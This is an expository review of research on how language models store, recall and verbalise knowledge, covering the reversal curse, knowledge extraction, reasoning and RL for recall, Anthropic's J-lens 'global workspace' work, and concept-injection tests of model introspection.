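Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name Tom Cruise as her son. This result is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each direction appeared in GPT-4's training text.

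The usual training method may explain why models fail to reverse facts. A model that trains on "A is B" adjusts its weights to predict B after reading A, but it never has to predict A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by hiding words in the training sentences and having models fill them in. On Berglund's invented celebrities, ordinary training gave almost no correct reversals. Filling in hidden words raised accuracy to 45 percent for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4 percent for BERT, an older model that can read text in both directions. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had already reported large improvements from training models on the text a second time with the word order reversed and the names left intact.

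Even the repaired models may store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for the two were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model probably stores the two separately, though they can't rule out a nonlinear link.

Calderon and colleagues argue instead that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, and that models have the association in both directions. On multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than direct ones for any of their 13 models, and they were easier for nine. But a multiple-choice question puts the missing name in the prompt. If "Oasis" is one of the options for who first played at the Boardwalk club, a model can go from the band to the venue without using the reverse direction. The result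 shows that the fact is stored in some form, but a model that stored it only in the forward direction could produce the same result.

So a failed reversal may combine both kinds of loss. The weights contain the fact in one direction but may contain nothing in the direction of the question. This fits Elhelo and colleagues' argument that models partly store a fact separately for each format.

### Memorised text that questions can't reach

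A model can also fail on questions in the original direction if it has memorised the fact as part of a longer text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

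Models trained on one biography per person reproduced the biographies' details almost perfectly, but their average accuracy on questions about the people in the test half was 9.7 percent. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, average accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Using larger models or making more passes over the single biographies did not fix the low accuracy.

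To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the biographies through a model and trained probes to predict each detail from the activations at several points in the text. When the model had seen only one biography of Anya Briar Forger, for example, a probe could barely predict her employer until the word just before it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the sequence of earlier details, so her name alone was not enough. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, a probe could predict all six details almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. This model had connected each detail to the person's name, which is what a question supplies.

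This is why Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish storing knowledge from being able to extract it. Their result also explains why real models do much better, since the internet describes well-known people in many ways and orders. Training on varied biographies of some people even improved answers about people who had only one biography. The models were very small and the biographies artificial, but later work found a similar pattern in larger models already trained on ordinary text.

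O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained on two fixed statements of each fact, others on 24 varied examples. The researchers marked answers with a lenient test, which accepted any answer that contained the fact, and a strict test, which required the right answer to the question. For example, if asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid, a model that only repeated the melting rule would pass the lenient test but fail the strict one. Models trained on fixed statements scored 26 to 28 points lower on the strict test than on the lenient one, compared with 3 to 4 points lower for models trained on varied examples.

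After Qwen3-4B had been taught twenty facts, its strict accuracy on the earlier ones was 1 percent with the first method and 46 percent with the second. O'Neill and colleagues then looked at facts taught by the first method on which the model failed every question. Learning such a fact had raised the probability of a standard sentence stating it, and a median of 69 percent of that rise (on a logarithmic scale) remained. So the later training had hidden much of what it seemed to erase, although a raised probability for one sentence is weak evidence that the model still has the fact in a usable form.

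### What thinking first recovers

A model can recall more facts when it writes out some reasoning before it answers, even if the question doesn't require reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can answer with reasoning on or off. It gave each model up to 100 attempts per question and measured how often at least one of the first k attempts was right (pass@k). Reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases, and its advantage often grew as k increased. The advantage should have shrunk if reasoning only made likely answers likelier.

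Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole improvement. Past a certain length, more filler lowered accuracy, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

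The content of the reasoning helps too, mostly by bringing up related facts. When Gemini was asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, it gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers took the facts from this list, removed the one that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. Gemini again answered correctly, but meaningless text of similar length did not help. Across both sets of questions, short lists of related facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

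The model generates these reminders itself, and they can be false. On one set of questions, 71.1 percent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning that the researchers could check was true, and 32.2 percent were right when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

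Thinking doesn't change the weights, so a fact that appears only with thinking must still come from the weights, either retrieved directly or inferred from other stored facts. Retrieval seems more common for simple facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without it, and at most about 20 percent of those it hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it reduced the difference between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2, possibly because a model can name candidates as it thinks and check each one in the forward direction.

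Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't by default reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this. Current models may therefore be able to recall more than they do now.

### Training a model to recall

Training can also improve recall when the model answers immediately. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program rewards the good ones, and the weights change to make rewarded answers more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact in the training questions.

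Across three models and four sets of questions, accuracy rose by about 27 percent on average in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. Models with up to 72 billion weights also improved.

Because the training didn't include the tested facts, it can't have taught them. But the models might have learned what sort of answer the questions call for, or how to guess better. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers should also teach some of that. On Natural Questions, it changed accuracy by less than 3 points, while reinforcement learning added 13 to 16, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved recall. The evidence is weaker on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, because fine-tuning achieved most of the same gain there.

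Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training, to see how often the models were already right. Among test questions that a model first got wrong, training corrected about 52 percent of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6 to 13 percent of those with none. The trained models' advantage also narrowed considerably with 256 attempts per question, because the original models could usually recall the same facts given enough tries. Training had mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

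The most useful training questions were those that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, and training on them alone produced 83 percent of the improvement from training on all the data. Some of the right answers turned up during the many further attempts made in training, and the reward then made them more common. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions, the models began at 4 to 5 percent accuracy and none improved meaningfully. The researchers think right answers came up too rarely for the reward to reinforce them much.

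## Which active contents a model can put into words

A fact is active once a model has recalled it, but the model may still be unable to say it. Activations also carry much information about the current text, such as its language and the length of its lines. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, is probably the most direct attempt yet to find out which of these contents a model can report. The researchers built a tool that finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers depend more on those directions than on the rest of its activations.

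### The Jacobian lens

The tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures which words a model would become more likely to say if one of its activations changed slightly. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let z(t′) be the activation at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. For a small change Δ in h, the effect is close to linear:

change in z(t′) ≈ [∂z(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · Δ

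The part in brackets is a Jacobian, which is a square table of numbers. The entry in row 3 and column 7 gives how much the third number of z changes per unit change in the seventh number of h. If that entry is 0.5, raising the seventh number of h by 0.01 raises the third number of z by 0.005. For a model with lists of 5,120 numbers, such as LLaMa2Chat-13B, the table would have about 26 million entries.

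The table differs from text to text, because the effect of a change depends on everything else the model is processing. The researchers therefore averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over all starting positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

They then multiplied this average by the unembedding matrix W, which turns a final activation into a score for every token. Each row of the product W·J(ℓ) belongs to one token and is as long as an activation. This row is the token's J-lens vector. It is the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. To read an activation h, the lens computes

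lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its last multiplication. The result is a ranked list of tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier.

Averaging over texts removes effects specific to one text. Suppose a quiz offers Spanish as option B. In that text, pushing the activation towards "Spanish" makes the model more likely to output "B", so a Jacobian computed from the quiz alone would link the direction to the letter. Few other texts use B for Spanish, so that link weakens in the average, while the link to the word "Spanish" remains because it occurs in many texts. The average therefore captures what a direction generally makes the model more likely to output, even if the present text gives no reason to output it.

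The lens can pick up words that the model is not about to say. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. It changed to "edly", the next piece of text, only in the last few layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

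Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with two older methods. The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer activation by W directly, with no Jacobian. The tuned lens adds a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. They used six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens was better than the other two at finding this word in every set. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is desirable in a tool meant to find what a model could say rather than what it will say next.

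In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could say or whether the lens fails there. They ran most of their tests on layers about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model.

### The J-space and how much it holds

The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation contains numbers, so combinations of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. Finding such a combination would therefore show nothing, so the researchers limited the number of vectors in a combination, usually to 25 at most, and allowed only positive amounts of each. The J-space is the set of all points these combinations can reach.

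The same thing works on a sheet of paper with three directions, pointing right, up, and diagonally down to the left. Adding positive amounts of all three can reach any point on the page. If only one direction can be used at a time, the reachable points form three lines running out from the centre. The nearest of these points to (3, 4) is (0, 4), on the upward line. This is the J-space part of (3, 4), and the remainder is (3, 0). Their squared lengths are 16 and 9, so the J-space part accounts for 16/25 of the total, or 64 percent.

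The share is much smaller in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers counted how many J-lens vectors they could add before another one improved the match to the activations less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 in the middle layers. Together, those vectors never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors are not 25 separate ideas, because the model seems to hold one category by activating many related vectors. When the model read a list of animals, the lens returned "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after only the first word, "shark". A few words into a list from one category, nearly all of its 80 words ranked high in the lens, including those the model had yet to read. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once across all the middle layers, and only one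 or two at any single layer.

The researchers also split the activations into simpler features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions. At most about 15 percent of these features lined up with the J-space, excluding those that mainly trigger the next token. The features outside the J-space mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

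### Splitting a concept in two

To test whether answers come from the J-space, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model said "Soccer". They then removed the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector and added an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, and the model said "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the lens reading could have reflected a decision made elsewhere. In that case, the edit would not have changed the answer.

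But another representation of rugby might have worked equally well, so the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They asked the model "Tell me about" each concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, called the J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance.

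The researchers repeated the swap separately with the J-space part and the remainder, choosing new items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The new item entered the top five on 59 percent of trials when they swapped the J-space part, 5 percent when they swapped the remainder, and 88 percent when they swapped pure J-lens vectors. They found a similar contrast when they added a concept to the activations and asked the model what it noticed.

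Later layers may have used the remainder to work out the concept again, in which case even the remainder's 5 percent would have passed through the J-space. To check, the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an unedited run at every position and layer, and the 5 percent fell to zero.

The researchers scaled all the edits to the same size. A part with 6.5 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the scaling made it nearly four times larger relative to the remainder than it was in the original vector. The experiment therefore shows which directions have more effect for a given amount of change, but doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

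The result also follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. They are the directions that make the model more likely to output a word, so we should expect pushing along them to make the model output it. The clamp has a similar problem. In the last layers, a token's J-lens vector is almost the same as its row in the unembedding matrix, so fixing that coordinate nearly fixes the token's score. If the clamp covered those layers, hardly anything could have made the model output the new word.

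Two-step questions largely avoid this circularity, because the concept the researchers edit is not the answer. One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens returned "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the answer matching the new concept on 70 percent of 50 prompts.

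The researchers also split these unspoken concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. They represented each concept by the average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways, minus the average over all the concepts. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they clamped the coordinates for the unspoken concept, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent.

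| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The right-hand column is better evidence, because that clamp targeted the unspoken concept rather than the answer. It also shows that content outside the J-space can change an answer, mostly by first changing what is in the J-space.

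### Writing in a language and naming it

The Spanish passage that Sonnet 4.5 called French but continued in Spanish was one of eight in an experiment with four kinds of task. The swap also changed answers that depended on knowing the language. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and asked for the currency before the euro, it named the franc instead of the peseta. But when the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the language switched partway through, the model still correctly said yes.

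The word "Spanish" ranked high in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task. So a word's presence in the J-space does not show that the model is using it for the task.

The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question. When the model continued the text, it could still have drawn on the unedited passage, including the J-space contents there. The experiment shows that naming a language and writing in it depend on different things, but doesn't prove that the writing bypasses the J-space altogether.

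In a second experiment, edits were made at every position. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* had found that a model tracks the length of its lines to break them in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with line breaks and asked it either to continue the passage, to state how many characters a line contained, or to give the first letter of that number.

In one passage, the model broke the lines of its continuation at about the right column, but no numbers appeared among the top words in the lens anywhere in the prompt. Replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line length, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same replacement changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more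 positions, although the model never wrote a number, and the replacement changed its answer from "F" to "S".

The failed replacement during the continuation is not strong evidence by itself, because the J-space contained hardly any numbers to replace. Their absence from the lens while the model was using the line's length is stronger evidence. The other passages showed much the same pattern.

### What a question changes

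The character count was active whether or not anyone asked for it, but it entered the J-space only when a question required it. When asked, the model gave the right number on nearly every trial, even though the count had not been in the J-space while the model was writing. Asking can therefore reach more than a snapshot of the J-space shows, and neither the 25 vectors nor the 10 percent of variance is an upper limit on what it can reach.

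Another experiment kept the passage the same and changed only the question before it. The researchers asked the model for either the next word or that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model gave the adjective "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear near the top of the lens output anywhere in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, the model answered correctly, and "adjective" or its abbreviation appeared near the top at three positions. The same happened with properties such as verb tense and British spelling. The model's choice of next word fit the property every time, so it was using the information whichever question it was asked.

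This helps explain why a probe can detect a property that the model isn't disposed to mention. The researchers trained probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed low in the lens ranking. Conversely, when they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens ranking, but the Python probe's reading hardly changed. So the J-space can contain something the model has been told to imagine, and a reader of the lens could mistake it for the model's assessment of the text.

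What a model can report depends partly on when it is asked. In the part-of-speech experiment, the question came first, so the model could bring the property into the J-space as it read. Later text can't change the activations at earlier positions, so a question at the end of a conversation can only retrieve what those activations already hold. Attention can do this in principle, but doesn't always succeed. Gurnee and colleagues cite a study by Bogdan and Lindsey, which found that models encode a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person and in another afterwards, and that direct questions could reach only information in the first format.

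Nobody has yet measured how much of the content outside the J-space a well-chosen question could move into it. The researchers haven't identified the mechanism that moves content into it, and they can't predict which tasks will use it.

### What a model can do with less of it

If answers and reasoning depend on the J-space, removing its contents should damage both and leave other abilities intact. At each position, over a band of layers, the researchers removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer.

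Over the widest band of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. It hardly affected judging sentiment, picking an answer out of a passage or answering multiple-choice questions. Performance on summarising, translating and answering trivia questions fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with its activations intact. Unlike trivia questions, multiple-choice questions include the right answer, a difference that also mattered in the tests of reversed facts.

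The model's performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. The researchers think the written steps replace intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Anthropic overstates this experiment by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. The edit removed ten vectors at positions where about 25 are typically active, and it left those for the most likely next words in place. Some of the abilities that survived may have relied on the remaining vectors. The results still suggest that a model can do a good deal of competent work with information it can't currently report.

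### What the lens misses

A feature with little variance can matter as much as one with a lot, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small network, so ten percent of the variance does not mean ten percent of the information. Later layers also respond unusually strongly to the J-space. In the middle of the model, the next layer's block of neurons amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

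The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. In a scenario about blackmail, it returned "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. The remainder of a concept vector may therefore contain content that the model can output, but only in several tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the lens to longer words. For about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stopped just before the word, and they averaged the activations at the stopping point. This "template lens" found "blackmail" as a whole word. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and swapping the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German". The J-lens became less reliable as the unspoken word took up more tokens, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. However,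 the template lens sometimes returns the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

Another version of the lens uses a trained model to propose whole phrases. On Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance on average, after a rescaling that evens out the different directions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10 percent for single tokens because of the rescaling and the different model. But the ceiling probably depends a good deal on how many words and phrases the lens can use.

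Numbers are another weakness. The researchers swapped one item for another, at normal strength, in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital or main language. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, which would make them hard to report at that moment, or it represents them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words, which would only make them hard for the lens to find. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

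### Reviews and a replication

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the work. According to this theory, the brain makes a few of its contents available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they find many parallels and connect them to consciousness, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

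Commenting on an early draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, and that nobody had shown content entering the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory requires. The Anthropic team responded with new experiments. The word lists address the first objection. For the second, the team fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other.

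Another experiment tested whether a model can deliberately avoid a word. The model read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France without naming it. In one task it had to name that country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier part of the middle layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second the model said "France" about five times as often as before. Removing the vector from the later part made "France" less likely in both tasks. So the J-space may play different roles at different depths, and a word that appears early in it may help the model avoid saying that word.

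In a technical review for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes that he was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He considers the J-lens a useful way to read it, but expects it to miss important content and produce many false positives.

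Nanda considered another explanation for the two-step results. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, so swapping the country would partly swap the answer too. The Anthropic team had tested this by making the swaps at different depths. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect at layers about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests Claude works out the concept before the answer. Nanda found this convincing for Claude.

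Nanda's own replication gave less clear results. With two junior researchers, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 texts. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken concept, so the simpler explanation may hold for Qwen, though Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and he thinks the cause may be mistakes in the replication or a weaker model.

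The Qwen work also showed how much the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens ranked high on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse without context. Pushing the activations away from them made the model less likely to recognise a pun. Nanda suspects that other models have similar representations, but a lens restricted to single English tokens would have no token for them.

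Nanda's conclusion that the core claims replicated is reasonable for the existence of a working memory, but the evidence on reporting is more limited. When his team swapped the item Qwen was representing, the effect on what it named was positive but weak. The experiments he lists don't include splitting concept vectors, so the contrast between 59 and 5 percent still rests on Anthropic's tests of its own model.

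## Whether a model notices a thought placed in its activations

Most of these experiments asked a model about a text or a task. An overseer might also ask a model about itself, such as whether something other than the user's question influenced its answer. Such reports are hard to check because usually nobody knows what the activations contained. Steering can solve this problem. If a researcher adds a vector for "bread" to a model's activations during a conversation that never mentions bread, the researcher knows what a correct report would be, and nobody could infer it from the text.

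It matters that the text doesn't reveal the thought, because a model can describe itself accurately without drawing on its internal state. For example, it may say that it is a transformer only because it learned to in training. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can know that fact better than an outsider with the same text could. Introspection here means a report about an internal state that depends on that state and not only on public evidence or guesswork.

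### Lindsey's protocol

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, including "trumpets" and "secrecy", by subtracting one average from another, as Gurnee and colleagues later did for their concept vectors.

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and asked what the thought was about if the model detected one. On injection trials, Lindsey added one of the vectors at a single layer, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The injection began just before the question and lasted until the end of the answer. Control trials had no injection, so any report of an injected thought was a false alarm.

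Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, the tested model had to answer coherently, say that it detected a thought, and name the right word or a closely related one. It also had to report the detection before or while naming the word, because otherwise it could have found the word by reading its own answer.

The yes-or-no question is the important part of the design. If the prompt had only asked what the model was thinking about, a vector for "love" could have made the model complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without first recognizing the injected thought. But the word "love" does not make the reply "yes, I detect an injected thought" more likely.

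Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey injected a thought at strength 2 about two-thirds of the way through the model. Strength 4 worked about as well, and very high strengths made the answers incoherent. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the older Claude models did worse. None of the public versions gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

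The 20 percent comes from the best combination of layer and strength, with 50 trials for each combination. A score of 10 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 33 percent, and choosing the best of many combinations tends to inflate the result. But Lindsey got a similar rate, 18 percent, with a reworded prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This also makes it unlikely that the model claimed a detection just so it could mention the word.

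The ability nearly disappeared when Lindsey did not explain the experiment to the model. Asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20 percent of the time without an injection and 42 percent of the time with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers after an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

### What holds the reports back

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have repeated the test on open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study Lindsey helped advise, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. They suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, so they removed that direction and ran the test again.

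| Model | Strength | Reports an injection | Reports it and names it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | about 39% | – | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | 2 | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | up to 4 | 40–42% | – | 42.3% |

The strengths are not comparable between Claude and Gemma, because activations differ in size from model to model.

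Removing the refusal direction raised Gemma's detections by 53 percentage points and its false alarms by only about 7, so it did more than make Gemma readier to report an injection. Gemma could detect more than its usual answers showed. But with the direction removed, it named the right concept in only 38 percent of the trials on which it reported an injection (24.1 / 63.8).

Macar and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector on correct answers for 400 concepts and added it to Gemma's activations throughout. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by about 75 points with no false alarms. This is less direct evidence of a hidden ability, since the vector could have taught Gemma part of the task. The researchers think it mostly made Gemma more likely to report what it could already detect, because detection still worked best at roughly the same layers.

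The model in the last row of the table claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. The researchers tested saved versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of training to find out when the ability to detect injections appears. The model began to distinguish real injections from control trials only after a stage that trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Pairs on any single topic were enough to produce some of the effect, so the model doesn't seem to have learned the ability from examples of introspection.

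Researchers found features in Gemma, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond to some kinds of disturbance and turn the gates down. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one, Gemma reported an injected thought in up to 25 percent of cases, although there was none. Gemma's report therefore depends on an internal check, but that check seems to respond to disturbances rather generally.

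### A signal that fades before the answer

In Lindsey's test, the injection continues while the model answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed it before asking. They fixed the wording of the first exchange of a conversation in advance and steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed that exchange. The model could then find the concept only in what it had stored from that exchange. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of collecting written answers.

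With a plain question, this probability was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could retrieve its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to only 0.8 percent without an injection, but to 39.9 percent with one.

They also used the logit lens to track the probability of "yes" across layers. The signal appeared at about layer 48 of 64. After an injection, the probability came close to 100 percent at around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The model has not finished processing the activations at these layers, so a reading near 100 percent doesn't mean that "yes" was its final answer. The readings do show that the output contains less of the signal than the layers just before it.

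The content of the explanation matters less than the main result suggests. With the same document, accuracy averaged over trials with and without injections was 84 percent with a prompt containing the false claim that the researchers had changed the model's weights, and 70 percent with the correct description. Accuracy was also 84 percent with meaningless filler text in place of the document and a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, and nobody can yet predict which prompt will help.

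Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen which of nine concepts they had injected. Qwen answered with a number from a list they shuffled each time, so a tendency to say the concept's name could not produce the right answer. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits of information. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, measured near the model's final layer. Qwen almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

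### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, either directly or by making it less sure of its usual "no". Lindsey checked this with 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no more "yes" answers than usual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a similar check and found that the probability of "yes" on factual questions changed by less than 0.2 points.

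Those checks are weaker than they look, because of how scores become probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and s is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", then

P(yes) = sigmoid(s)

Going from 0.8 to 39.9 percent means raising s by about 4.4. If the model has a 0.001 percent probability of answering "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater, the same increase in s raises that probability to only 0.08 percent. Counting answers would not detect this change. *Introspection or entropy?*, a critique based on open models, therefore compares the scores themselves, and reports that injection also makes models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Macar and colleagues mention a similar result for Mistral 22B when it is asked whether 1 + 1 = 3.

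Questions without a clear answer make a better control, because a push of 4.4 would take a model from 50 to 99 percent. On questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, Qwen's average moved by at most 8 points. This is evidence against a uniform push of that size, provided Qwen was really undecided on the individual questions. But its answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they moved more than its answers to the question about injection.

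Macar and colleagues have another argument against the idea that injection simply pushes the model toward "yes". They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the result, then injected its opposite. If detection came from a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both injections triggered detection in 23 percent of cases. This rules out a single direction as the whole explanation, though two opposite injections could still both make a model less sure of its "no".

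In a comment on the essay *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a researcher describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. Neither a bias towards answering "yes" nor general uncertainty would help the model pick the right sentence. Larger models were more accurate.

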